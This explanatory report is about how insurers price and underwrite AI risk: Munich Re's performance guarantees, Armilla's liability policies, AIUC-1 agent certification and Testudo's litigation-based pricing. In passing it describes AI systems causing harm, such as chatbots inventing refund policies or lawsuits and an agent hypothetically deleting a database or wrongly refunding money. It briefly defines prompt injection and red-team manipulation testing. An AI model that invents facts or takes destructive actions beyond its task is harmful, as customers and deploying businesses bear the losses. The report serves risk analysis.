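All the numbers in this example are invented. A vendor tests its fraud detector on 2,000 past frauds and finds that it missed 60, or 3%. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 2.3% to 3.8%. An online shop expects 5,000 fraud attempts next year, and the vendor guarantees the shop that the detector will miss no more than 3.5% of them, or 175. The insurer pays $1,000 for each miss beyond that.

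If the true rate were exactly 3%, the shop would expect 150 misses, and bad luck would push the number above 175 in about 2% of years. But the insurer doesn't know the true rate. Once it allows for that uncertainty, the chance of a breach rises to about 14%. A year with a breach would have about 14 excess misses on average, which cost $14,000, so the expected payout is 14% of that, or roughly $2,000 a year. Small changes in the terms or the test make a large difference:

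| Terms and test | Chance of a payout | Expected payout per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% threshold, 2,000 test frauds | 14% | $2,000 |
| 4% threshold, 2,000 test frauds | 2% | $200 |
| 3.5% threshold, 20,000 test frauds with the same 3% miss rate | 3% | $200 |
| No threshold: the insurer pays for every miss | Practically certain | $150,000 |

The last row is plausible. Munich Re's FAQ describes a vendor that guarantees to catch all fraud, with a payout for each fraud it misses. The show notes of Data Science Conversations, a podcast, mention a guarantee of 100% accuracy for detecting faults in solar panels. The premium for such a guarantee has to cover the ordinary errors that everyone expects, so the vendor is mostly paying in instalments for losses it could have budgeted for itself, although the promise may be easier to sell.

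Test-based insurance works best in a case like this, where the detector has one narrow task, both sides can agree on whether it made a mistake, and each mistake costs a roughly known amount. For example, Munich Re explains on its podcast page that FUGU, an anti-fraud company, guarantees online sellers against chargebacks (payments reversed after a customer disputes them) on transactions it has accepted. The amount at stake is the value of the transaction. The worst case is also limited, since 5,000 fraud attempts would cost the insurer about $4.8 million if the detector in the invented example stopped working altogether. Munich Re's product page, *aiSure™*, describes AI insurance as suited to frequent, individually small losses. These are also the losses for which a test of reasonable size produces enough errors to count.

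### Drift

A model can pass its test and get worse later. Munich Re expressly covers this drift, and Prosiegel distinguishes two forms of it. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a lender that used to serve homeowners starts lending to students. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. For instance, a pattern of small payments that was once harmless may become typical of a new scam, which a fraud detector will miss even though the payments look familiar.

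Drift could easily cost the insurer more than the sampling error in the example above. Suppose there is a 5% chance that fraudsters find a new trick and the miss rate doubles to 6%. The detector would then miss 300 frauds, 125 more than the guarantee allows, and the insurer would pay $125,000. This adds about $6,000 to the expected payout, bringing it to around $8,000. About three quarters of that total depends on the 5% estimate, which can't be determined by testing the detector on past frauds.

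Munich Re's published research doesn't supply it either. Ghandwani and colleagues acknowledge that most practical problems involve drift, which their method does not yet handle. Munich Re is therefore selling cover for a risk that this method leaves out. It presumably relies on stress tests, past variation in the model's accuracy, and the gap between expected and guaranteed performance. Past variation is a decent guide to seasonal changes but a poor guide to new scams.

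Munich Re also insures a loan-screening model from MKIII, a start-up that serves American credit unions and community banks. According to Lucas's *AI makes mistakes?*, the policy pays if defaults exceed the model's prediction because of "excess errors" by the model, but not if the cause is a recession or a change in interest rates. According to Munich Re's product page, the cover includes data drift and shifts in borrower behaviour. These are hard to separate from a recession, because people who lose their jobs also behave differently as borrowers. If the model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 4% do so in a bad year, someone has to decide how much of the excess to attribute to the model's errors. The insurer could compare the defaults with those at similar lenders that use other models, but a measured trigger was supposed to avoid that kind of investigation.

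MKIII says its lenders have together paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions of dollars of cover. This suggests that the premium is roughly a tenth of the limit, though with such round figures the true ratio could vary widely. MKIII's co-founder says the main benefit is that lenders can hold less capital against the loans. This makes the insurer's estimate more important, because a lender with less capital is in more trouble if the cover turns out not to apply.

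### Generative models and agents

Munich Re says it insured its first large language model in 2019. It told Computer Weekly that it regards a hallucination as an error, a familiar type of risk. In its white paper, Munich Re explains why these errors are harder to insure. A generative model usually has no single correct output to compare with, and people may not notice a false statement until much later. The model can also be excellent at one task and bad at another, so an overall score is a poor guide to how well it will perform in any particular use.

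The white paper proposes narrowing the problem. The developer restricts the topics and format of questions, and Munich Re and the developer build the test together and define in advance what counts as false or harmful. Each answer then either passes or fails, as with a fraud detector. This could work well for a chatbot that only explains a shop's refund policy. But somebody still has to grade the answers, and graders make mistakes. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are false, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly fails 2% of the good ones, the measured error rate is about 3%. A guarantee of at most 2% would then appear to be breached when it wasn't.

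Updates also make the guarantee difficult, because the company that maintains the underlying model can change it without much explanation. The white paper cites 2023 research that found GPT-4 got worse at some tasks over time. If Munich Re expects or detects a serious decline, it can pause the guarantee, adjust the threshold or change the price. These options protect the insurer but return much of the risk of decline to the customer. A pause is the harshest option because it removes cover when the customer has the most reason to want it.

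The size of the damage also has little to do with the error rate. Inventing a shop's opening hours and inventing a drug dose each count as one hallucination, but the wrong dose can kill someone. For generative AI, the white paper describes cover that pays if damage occurs and the model has also performed below the agreed level. Suppose the guarantee allows false statements in 1% of answers and the chatbot makes them in only 0.5%. If one of those answers leads to a $2 million judgment, cover on those terms wouldn't pay, because the chatbot's error rate is within the guarantee.

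Agents are harder to price from their test records because they act on their own errors. A customer-service agent may refund $20 to the wrong person or delete the customer database. Its next steps also depend on what it has just done, so testers can't easily collect a representative sample of its work.

Munich Re also proposes using tests to estimate legal risks. For privacy, testers would simulate many attacks on a model and use the success rate to estimate how often losses will occur. As usual with red teaming, though, nobody knows how often real attackers will try. For copyright, testers would measure how often the output resembles protected work, although courts may judge similarity differently from a program. For discrimination, Munich Re concedes that the owner of a model that does well on the agreed fairness measure can still lose in court. In the white paper, Munich Re said it wanted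 to move from performance cover to full liability cover as the law became clearer. It has since moved some way towards this, and now advertises a policy that covers copyright lawsuits over a model's output, including the legal costs.

A portfolio of such policies is safer if the models fail at different times. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), by researchers at Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, examines whether models tend to make the same mistakes. Models of similar design often did when trained on the same data. Correlated mistakes were more widespread among eight language models adapted to classify financial news than among the image classifiers tested. The researchers scored the models on identical test items, so the results probably overstate how correlated errors would be among clients whose models handle different customers, but they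 still give insurers a reason not to assume that errors are independent.

### Armilla's move from warranties to liability

Armilla, a Canadian company founded in 2020, also focused first on model performance. In 2023 it joined the Lloyd's Lab, a programme for insurance start-ups, where it met the insurer Chaucer. The two companies first offered a warranty-style product and then, in April 2025, launched a liability policy. Insurance Journal (2025) attributes the change to demand for broader liability protection. Armilla is a coverholder, so insurers at Lloyd's pay the claims.

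Under a warranty, payment depends on the model's measured performance, but under a liability policy it depends on whether the client is legally responsible for somebody else's loss. Armilla uses the test result to help decide whether to offer liability cover and on what terms, but the result doesn't directly determine a claim. A client whose model has met every target can therefore still claim, which closes the gap in the $2 million example. However, the insurer takes on the uncertainty about lawsuits that a performance guarantee avoids.

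The insurance still covers drift. InsurTech Analyst's *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch pioneering AI liability insurance* lists the degradation of a model's performance over time among the covered causes, along with other deviations from expected behaviour. A client needs an earlier measurement to show that a model has degraded, and the assessment before cover could provide one. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports that the cover also requires ongoing assessments of model quality. These would help to catch a decline before it causes a loss and to date it afterwards.

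Before agreeing to insure a model, Armilla tests it for vulnerabilities and checks whether the client's risk management follows international standards, according to Newsmax. This testing is closer to red teaming than to Munich Re's count of errors, so it is more useful for refusing a risk or requiring fixes than for setting a price. Armilla also does conventional performance evaluations, including one of MKIII's loan model, for which it helped obtain cover from reinsurers. Armilla is therefore both evaluator and underwriter, as is AIUC, which ties its policies to its own certification.

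Armilla declines to insure anything related to medical diagnostics, and applications focused on mental health, whatever the test results are. It probably avoids diagnostics because of the severity of errors, as a single missed tumour can lead to a claim for millions. A model that looks for tumours in scans still has a narrow task and a measurable error rate, much like a fraud detector, and Ghandwani and colleagues open their paper on error rates with the detection of skin cancer. Mental health chatbots are hard to insure both because their conversations are open-ended and because they can cause terrible harm.

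Armilla and Chaucer also sell a package called Vanguard AI, which addresses which policy should pay for a loss. Chaucer's policy covers data breaches, outages and failures of technology services, while Armilla's covers losses from an AI model's behaviour where no cyber event has occurred. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* says that predefined rules allocate losses that involve more than one of these causes. This should reduce disputes between the two insurers and the risk that neither policy covers a client's loss.

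### Limits and claims

Munich Re offers limits of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to a spokesman cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Mosaic's version of aiSure offers up to €15 million. Armilla (2026) announced in January that it had raised its maximum to $25 million per organisation, and it names Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex among its backers. These maximums are the companies' own figures, and many clients will get less.

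There is much less information about claims. Bertram says there is already claims experience with this kind of cover, but he gives no figures. Neither Munich Re nor Armilla appears to have published how much it has paid out, how many models it has evaluated, or how many it has turned down. Munich Re's record would be especially useful because the company should have both predicted and actual error rates for policies going back to 2018. Comparing them would show how well tests predict losses for narrow models. Publishing the comparison would also help competitors set their prices, which may be why Munich Re hasn't done so.

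## AIUC-1: certification and testing as the basis of a policy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, tests and insures AI agents, as Armilla does with AI models, but it also writes the standard it tests them against. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) reported that Rune Kvist, a co-founder, predicted a $500 billion market and expected insurance for AI agents to become as common as cyber insurance.

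AIUC's business has three parts: a standard, an audit and insurance. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, Kvist's co-founder Rajiv Dattani argues that each part depends on the others. He says insurers need clear requirements to tell good risks from bad ones. Audits are needed because companies could otherwise claim to meet the requirements without being checked. Companies have a reason to comply if it gets them insurance or makes their insurance cheaper.

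### What the standard requires

The July 2026 version of the standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements in six areas. AIUC supplied the text with its *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Area | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another customer |
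| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent, and stop it from exceeding its authority |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful advice and answers outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent hallucinations and unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change, and keep logs |
| Society | 2 | Prevent the agent's use in cyberattacks or for weapons of mass destruction |

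Each requirement has one or more controls, which are specific measures a company can take. Limebear counts 130 controls, half mandatory and half optional, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. Which ones apply depends on what the agent can do, so an agent that writes software has to meet requirements that don't apply to one that only answers the phone.

Some whole requirements are optional too, including the one that companies flag high-risk answers for a person to review. An underwriter therefore can't assume that a certified agent has any human review.

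Most of AIUC-1's requirements concern policies and safeguards, which an auditor can check by reading documents and looking at how the company has set up the agent. Under six of them, outsiders must test the agent at least every three months. The testers try to manipulate the agent and look for harmful answers, answers outside its job, hallucinations, unsafe use of tools, and any other risks the company has defined.

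For an insurer, some of the safeguards may be more useful than the tests because they limit the size of a loss. AIUC-1 calls for rate limits and transaction caps on agents that use tools by themselves. For example, if software outside the model stops a customer-service agent from refunding more than $200 at a time or making more than 50 refunds a day, the agent can't lose more than $10,000 a day in refunds. If the company takes three days to notice a malfunction, the loss is at most $30,000. An underwriter can calculate these limits without knowing the agent's error rate.

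In its FSB filing, AIUC also suggests that financial firms record the largest transactions an agent can make, how fast it can make them, how many sensitive records it can reach, and how long it would take to detect and reverse its mistakes. These would be much better measures of exposure than a firm's revenue.

AIUC can revise the standard every quarter. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* counts 49 requirements in the January 2026 version, and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that this version introduced many controls for voice agents. Frequent revision helps the tests keep up with new attacks but makes results harder to compare. If an agent fails 1% of its tests in January and 2% in July, the agent may have got worse or the tests may have got harder.

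### From a hallucination rule to a certificate

AIUC-1's requirement D001 is that companies implement "safeguards or technical controls to prevent hallucinated outputs". The controls under it are more specific. A company should check facts where it can, flag low-confidence answers, and require sources for factual claims. It may also show users how confident the agent is.

A bank might use an AI phone agent to answer questions about fees. To meet D001, the bank could restrict the agent to its published fee list and have it refer callers to a person when the list has no answer. An auditor can confirm that the bank has set this up, but that check doesn't measure how often the agent still invents a fee.

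The next requirement, D002, covers that. Outside testers must look for hallucinations at least once a quarter. They might ask the bank's agent about a fee that doesn't exist, or insist that a colleague of the agent quoted a lower fee. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, which reproduces this part of the standard, lists what the test report must contain: the risks tested, the method, the findings, and a record of improvements with deadlines. A third requirement, E003, is a plan for responding to hallucinations that cost customers a lot of money, with a named person in charge.

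None of these requirements sets a maximum hallucination rate. Under the published text, the bank could meet D002 with an agent that invents a fee in 2% of test calls, provided the report records the failures and the bank works on them. AIUC may well have stricter limits of its own. According to the show notes for *AIUC-1: The First Compliance Framework for AI Agents*, a podcast interview with Dattani and an auditor, an agent either passes thousands of adversarial scans or doesn't. But an outsider can't work out the agent's failure rate from the certificate alone.

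AIUC-1 does include one figure for performance. It requires companies to decide which changes to an agent need formal approval, and gives a 10% change in the agent's test performance as an example. This threshold is loose for an accurate agent. If the share of correct answers fell from 98% to 89%, the agent would make more than five times as many mistakes without reaching the threshold. An insurer that priced the policy on 98% accuracy would want to know about a much smaller change.

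According to Limebear, certification takes about four to eight weeks and has four stages. A review first compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard. The company then fixes the gaps, AIUC tests the agent as it runs in production, and an outside audit firm examines the evidence. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC says it makes that decision itself after reviewing the material. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, gives the same account as AIUC.

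The certificate lasts 12 months, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* notes that it stays valid only if the quarterly tests continue. Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails one of these tests. If the bank's agent fails in the sixth month of a year-long policy, the insurer could end up covering an agent that no longer meets the standard, unless the policy addresses this.

### The ElevenLabs policy

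On February 11, 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices and voice agents, announced the first policy based on an AIUC-1 certificate. The company reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The test scenarios came from documented failures of real AI systems, including hallucinations and prompt injection (hidden or disguised instructions that make an agent act against its owner's wishes).

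The tests average only about 417 per category. Even if the agents had passed every test in a category of that size, their true failure rate on such tests could plausibly be as high as 0.7%. ElevenLabs doesn't say how many tests its agents failed, only that the results confirmed their "robustness for enterprise deployment". It also says the tests produce the "empirical risk profiles" that insurers need. This is only partly right, because the tests are mostly red teaming, which doesn't measure how often losses occur.

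Companies can now insure against risks such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information, according to ElevenLabs. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, lists data leakage and financial losses from hallucinations. But ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't mention a limit, a deductible or any exclusions, so readers can't tell how much the policy would pay in a bad year.

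It is also unclear which insurers would pay claims. In the announcement, Kvist refers only to "leading insurers". Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, cites unnamed media reports that Beazley, an insurer in the Lloyd's market, is among the companies backing AIUC's policies. The podcast's show notes mention insurance through Lloyd's of London, which is consistent with those reports. But ElevenLabs names no insurer, so Beazley's role in this policy is unconfirmed.

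The tests covered ElevenLabs' own agent platform, but most of the risk comes from what its customers do with it. Customers run more than three million voice agents on the platform, each with its own instructions, data and connections to other software. ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform are "up to 75% of the way" to certification. The remaining requirements presumably cover much of what makes one customer riskier than another.

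AIUC acknowledged this problem to the FSB, saying that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use of the system is properly configured and controlled. By that reasoning, an underwriter should treat ElevenLabs' certificate as evidence about the shared platform and test each customer's agent separately. At least one customer, the Italian property website Immobiliare.it, has had its own enquiry agent certified. Certification took four weeks, and Limebear reports that setting up the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. If that is typical, separate tests are cheap enough for fairly small policies.

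Other certified companies include UiPath, an automation software company audited by Schellman, and Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for audit firms. Certified companies don't have to buy insurance, so the number of certificates doesn't show how many policies AIUC has sold.

### Other standards and test scores

A company that applies for AI insurance may already have other certificates. Fieldguide, for example, is also certified to ISO 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (unrelated to the Insurance Services Office, the source of the AI exclusions). An accredited firm first checks how the company's system for managing AI is designed, then whether it works in practice. The certificate is valid for three years, with a check every year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The auditor examines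 how the company manages its AI, so two companies can both hold the certificate even if one's chatbot makes ten times as many mistakes as the other's.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is voluntary guidance and has no certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also has an assurance programme called STAR for AI. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* lists checks for auditors, including whether a company's audits cover AI features, whether the company audits those features when it releases new versions, and how it tracks and fixes problems. An auditor can make these checks without running the agent.

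AIUC-1 is more useful for pricing than ISO 42001 or the NIST framework because it requires someone to test the agent and record the result, though it doesn't publish a minimum score. Limebear says the tests produce pass and fail rates for each risk category, and the company gets a full breakdown. An underwriter should ask for that breakdown, because the certificate alone is much less informative.

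ISO 42001 still has some value to an insurer, because a company that manages changes well is less likely to introduce a serious fault after the test. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser recommends that buyers look for both certificates. An insurer could reasonably do the same, using the AIUC-1 results to judge the agent and the ISO certificate to judge the company that runs it.

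### AIUC's financial interest in the result

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. A strict tester would lose certification clients and the chance to sell them insurance.

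AIUC's founders reply that they have reason to be strict because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. This argument is stronger the more of each loss AIUC bears. AIUC is an MGA, so a separate insurer pays the claims. Mindgard says that AIUC earns a commission on the premiums, and that part of this commission may depend on whether the policies are profitable for the insurer.

Suppose a policy costs $100,000 and AIUC's commission is 20%, or $20,000 (the figures are invented). If the agent then causes a $1 million loss that the policy covers in full, the insurer pays $1 million and AIUC keeps its $20,000. If half the commission depended on profit, AIUC would lose $10,000, or 1% of the claim. If AIUC instead had to pay the first 10% of every claim, the same loss would cost it $100,000, five times its commission, which would give it a strong reason not to certify a bad agent.

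AIUC also has a reputation to protect. An insurer that lost money on certified agents could stop backing AIUC's policies, and a young company might not survive that. This incentive is real but slow, because liability claims can take years to arrive, while AIUC earns its commission when it sells the policy. The rating agencies also had reputations to protect. The founders' reply also doesn't apply to companies that get a certificate without buying a policy, since AIUC then faces no insurance loss, however lenient the test was.

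Another problem with AIUC's independence is that it partly tests its own advice. Schellman explains that AIUC's team helps clients fix gaps in their policies and safeguards before AIUC tests the agent. This probably makes the agents safer, and insurers have long advised clients on how to prevent losses. But if AIUC recommends a filter that blocks the attacks it is about to try, the agent will do better in the test than it would against a new attack.

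Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and doesn't advise the companies it audits. But Zeltser points out that companies choose their own auditors, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Companies also choose which agent to certify, and which tools and data to include. A bank could get certification for an agent that explains fees and leave out the connection that lets it move money. An underwriter can deal with such omissions quite easily by covering only the configuration that AIUC tested.

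The two "society" requirements depend least on independent testing. For both, AIUC-1 relies on the model developer's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is understandable, because a property website can't be expected to test whether the model behind its phone agent could help build a weapon. But on these risks, the certificate adds nothing the underwriter couldn't learn from the developer's published results.

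AIUC is open about its commercial interest, and it warns in its FSB filing that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". This applies to AIUC's own tests. If they miss a certain kind of attack, every certified agent could be vulnerable to it, and an insurer that accepts only certified agents would have the same weakness across its portfolio. The insurer would have created this accumulation risk through its own choice of clients. It could reduce the risk by paying another firm to test a sample of the certified agents with different methods.

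### Pass marks and graded scores

Another objection to basing insurance on a certificate is that the certificate hides the differences between the agents that pass, as a release gate does. Two older insurance schemes show when this matters.

Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, as Trout and colleagues recount. UL's engineers test products against safety standards, and manufacturers can put the UL mark on products that pass. Kvist cites UL as a model for AIUC. A pass mark works well for a lamp because an insurer doesn't price each lamp in a building separately and only needs to know that the wiring is unlikely to start a fire. The next lamp from the same factory will also be almost identical to the one tested.

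An agent differs in both respects. Its failure rate can be the main thing an underwriter wants to price, and its owner can change it the day after the test. The insurers that founded UL paid for fires, so a lax test would have cost them money. AIUC, by contrast, tests the agents while another company carries most of the risk.

The other scheme is the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which the Insurance Services Office uses to grade American communities. It awards points for factors such as the fire department, water supply and emergency call handling, then converts the total into a class from 1 (the best) to 10. Insurers can use the class to set premiums for buildings in the community. Unlike a pass mark, the schedule gives a town that is already adequate a reason to improve, because a better class may bring cheaper insurance.

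Trout and colleagues want somebody to develop a similar schedule for AI agents. It might award points for transaction caps, human review and low failure rates in tests. Insurers could also treat a platform such as ElevenLabs' the way they treat a town under the fire schedule. A town's class applies to all its buildings, but an insurer can still charge less for a building with sprinklers. Every agent on a platform could likewise start from the platform's score, and the insurer could adjust the price for each customer's own safeguards.

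The hard part is deciding how much each point is worth. Fire insurers can use their long claims records to check whether buildings in class 3 have smaller losses than those in class 6, but nobody has such records for AI agents. If a company reduces its agent's failure rate from 0.9% to 0.3%, its expected losses might fall by two thirds, or hardly change if the remaining failures are the expensive ones.

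AIUC can partly answer the objection because, as an underwriter, it can see the detailed results and doesn't have to treat all certified agents alike. When AIUC launched, Fortune reported that its prices would reflect how safe a system is. Dattani goes further, saying insurers can "plug and play" the results of red teaming into their pricing models. That is too optimistic without data on how often attacks occur, but the results could still help an insurer rank agents and charge more for the riskier ones.

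Even a ranking requires similar tests, though. *AIUC-1*, on the anonymous wiki ai-era.pages.dev, quotes UiPath's announcement of "more than 2,000" test scenarios, far fewer than ElevenLabs' 5,835. The difference may be sensible, because AIUC chooses tests to suit each agent, but it means a 1% failure rate for one company may not be better than a 2% rate for another. AIUC could make the results more comparable by giving every customer-service agent the same tests and keeping them secret so companies can't tune their agents to pass.

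## Testudo: estimating the cost of losses from lawsuits

Testudo, a managing general agent in the Lloyd's market, insures companies against lawsuits over generative AI without testing their AI. It entered the market in January 2026 and sets its prices using a database of AI litigation. George Lewin-Smith, its co-founder and chief executive, told Insurance Times that other insurers had called the market impossible for lack of data, but that Testudo had the data. Freddie Scarratt of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re said in The Royal Gazette's *AI liability a new frontier for insurers* that insurers can look at the lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them".

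### Who can buy the policy

Testudo's customers are medium and large companies that use generative AI made by others, for example in a customer-service chatbot. Big “I” reports that Testudo won't yet insure developers, vendors that sell AI as a service, or firms that modify a foundation model for a particular use. The policy pays legal costs and damages if the AI's output injures or defames someone, damages property, infringes intellectual property or discloses protected information. It also covers purely financial losses to third parties, such as the Air Canada passenger's.

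These companies usually can't pass the cost on to the vendor. Standard vendor contracts typically cap the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees, according to Risk & Insurance. A retailer that pays $60,000 a year for its chatbot could recover at most $60,000 of a $4 million settlement.

American Banker's *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings* reported that Testudo planned to offer limits of up to $10 million, but Insurance Insider's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s* reported a limit of $8.5 million at launch. Atrium and QBE later joined Apollo in backing the policy, and Atrium said the new maximum was $9.25 million per client.

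Lewin-Smith told S&P Global (Ross 2026) that Testudo can give a quote within an hour, based on "high-level factors" about the client's base model provider, its use of AI and its business. A client with a carefully tested chatbot gets no credit for the test results, just as under a blanket exclusion, but it also doesn't have to pay for an audit.

### What court records show

Even if a test shows that a chatbot gives wrong answers, the underwriter doesn't know who would sue or what the suit would cost. Court records show the plaintiff, the legal claim, how far the case went and sometimes how it ended. Testudo adds new state, federal and foreign lawsuits to its database every day and, according to American Banker, has built pricing models on them.

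Many of these suits have little to do with a chatbot's error rate. Risk & Insurance reports that, in Testudo's data, patent claims account for 11.9% of US generative AI suits and copyright claims for 11.2%. A chatbot can infringe a patent without making any errors, and no performance evaluation would reveal the infringement.

The type of legal claim also affects how likely the plaintiff is to win. Under strict liability, which American courts apply to many defective products, the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Anderson Kill, a law firm, considers whether this rule could extend to AI systems. For now it generally doesn't apply to deployers, but they can be liable for failing to take reasonable care, as the adjudicator found Air Canada had. Test results could therefore matter in court even if the insurer ignored them when it set the price. A company has a better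 defence if it can show that it tested carefully, but a test report listing many faults that nobody fixed would help the plaintiff.

Legal costs are harder to find because lawyers' bills are usually private. An insurer can estimate them from the court file, which shows how long a case lasted and how many rounds of argument it went through. These costs matter because the insurer pays them even if its client wins.

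The most common types of claim have also changed. In June 2025 Testudo listed breach of contract, invasion of privacy and misrepresentation as the most common, according to Insurance Edge's *US News* (2025). By its next report, patent and copyright infringement were the most common, according to Insurance Insider US's *AI litigation up 137% in 2025*. Either plaintiffs changed what they sued over or Testudo changed how it sorts the suits. Prices based on the first list would have been out of date before Testudo sold a policy.

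### Sums claimed and sums paid

The best-known cases range from a few hundred dollars to more than a billion.

| Case | Sum claimed | Sum paid or agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger against Air Canada, over its chatbot's invented refund policy | Part of the fare | C$812, including interest and fees, under a 2024 ruling |
| Wolf River Electric against Google, over false statements in an AI search summary | More than $110 million | None reported |
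| Authors against Anthropic, over pirated books | Damages for about 500,000 books | $1.5 billion, in a September 2025 settlement |
| Suits against OpenAI over suicides of ChatGPT users | No total reported | None reported; the suits were pending in February 2026 |

Wolf River, a solar company in Minnesota, says that Google's AI summary described a nonexistent lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, and that customers then cancelled their contracts. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the company estimates its lost sales in 2024 at $25 million and wants $110 million in damages, more than four times as much. An insurer that recorded $110 million as the cost of a false statement would be using the plaintiff's opening demand.

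The Anthropic settlement came to about $3,000 per book, but it is a poor guide to what a business that deploys AI might pay. Authors sued over how Anthropic obtained the books, and ordinary users of its models had no part in that. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI copyright cases hit 125 on 250th birthday of United States* (2026) counts 125 copyright suits against AI companies, with OpenAI the most frequent defendant, but Testudo doesn't insure such companies. Lewin-Smith argues that a business takes on copyright risk as soon as it adopts a model trained on protected work. That may prove right, but a developer's settlement doesn't show how much of the liability would fall on the business.

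*AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026) finds that AI lawsuits first targeted developers but now increasingly target deployers. Testudo should get more relevant data as the cases against deployers end, though many will take years.

In its June 2025 release, Testudo put the median settlement of an AI lawsuit at about $4 million. Mixides (2025), in *Testudo launches AI insurance underwriting platform backed by Lloyd's Lab*, reported the same figure as an average, but the two can differ greatly. If five suits settled for $0.5 million, $1 million, $4 million, $6 million and $50 million, the median would be $4 million, but the average, which determines the expected loss, would be $12.3 million. With its limit of $9.25 million, however, Testudo would pay only that much of the largest settlement, and its average payment would be about $4.2 million. The median is therefore less misleading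 for Testudo than for the client, who would pay the other $40.75 million.

The median also leaves out suits that a court dismissed or the plaintiff dropped. These cost the insurer legal fees but no settlement, so the average cost of a suit is probably lower than the average cost of a settled one.

### What the database misses

Lawsuits lag behind the events that cause them. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Big Dollar Suits Dominate Data on New Investor Class Actions* (2025) calls investors' suits "a delayed reflection" of events, and the same is true of suits over chatbots. The Air Canada ruling came two years after the chatbot's bad advice, even though it was a small claim before a tribunal. The delay matters less to Testudo because its policy covers claims made during the year, and many of next year's suits will also be about old systems. But the database contains almost nothing about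 the agents that clients are installing now.

Most settlements are secret. Those that become public tend to come from class actions, in which one suit covers a large group of people and an American court has to approve the settlement in public. These settlements are often large, so if Testudo's median comes mostly from public ones, it may well be too high for an ordinary dispute between a company and one customer.

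Many disputes never reach court. Deloitte Australia partially refunded the Australian government for a $290,000 report after an investigation found quotations and references that AI had invented. A database of lawsuits would miss this loss. It would also miss a suit by a rejected borrower who never learned that AI had made the decision, since the complaint wouldn't mention AI.

Even a complete list of lawsuits wouldn't give a frequency, because it doesn't include the companies that used AI and weren't sued. Suppose the database contains 20 suits last year against companies over their customer-service chatbots, with an average cost of $4 million (the numbers are invented):

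| Companies using such chatbots | Suits per company per year | Expected loss per company |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.1% | $4,000 |
| 200,000 | 0.01% | $400 |

The court records are identical in both rows, but the right premium differs by a factor of ten. A survey could narrow the range. Big “I” cites a Bain & Company figure that 95% of American companies use generative AI, but that figure counts a company whose staff use it to draft emails the same as one whose chatbot talks to a million customers. An insurer would need the number of companies with each kind of use, and preferably the number of conversations.

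Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Testudo ranks California, Illinois, New York, Texas and Delaware as the states with the most AI lawsuits. California has the most people, so its first place is weak evidence of the risk to any one company there. Illinois ranks above Texas with less than half the population. One likely reason is its biometric privacy law, which lets people sue companies that collect face or voice data without consent. Delaware is small, but many American companies are incorporated there, so plaintiffs can sue them there.

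Testudo will eventually be able to calculate a lawsuit rate from its own clients, because it knows how many it insures and what they use AI for, but this will take a long time. With 500 clients, it would expect one suit every two years at the higher rate in the example and one every 20 years at the lower rate. Three years without a suit would be unsurprising at either rate.

Armilla (2025) also keeps a litigation database, but combines it with tests of the client's model. This is sensible because the lawsuits help estimate the severity of losses, while the tests help distinguish between clients. The method still requires an estimate of how many bad answers lead to a lawsuit.

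### The 978% figure

Insurers and journalists often quote a 978% rise in US lawsuits involving generative AI from 2021 to 2025. The figure comes from *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a March 2026 report by Hill and Pocock that Gallagher Re produced with Testudo and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Testudo benefits from an alarming figure, but the figure may still be right.

A rise of 978% means nearly eleven times as many suits. Risk & Insurance also reports more than 700 suits from 2020 to 2025, with growth of 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025. Together, these figures imply about 30 to 35 suits in 2021 and around 350 in 2025. Because the 2021 count is so low, small errors in it greatly change the growth rate. If the search had missed 15 suits from 2021, the true growth would be roughly 630%.

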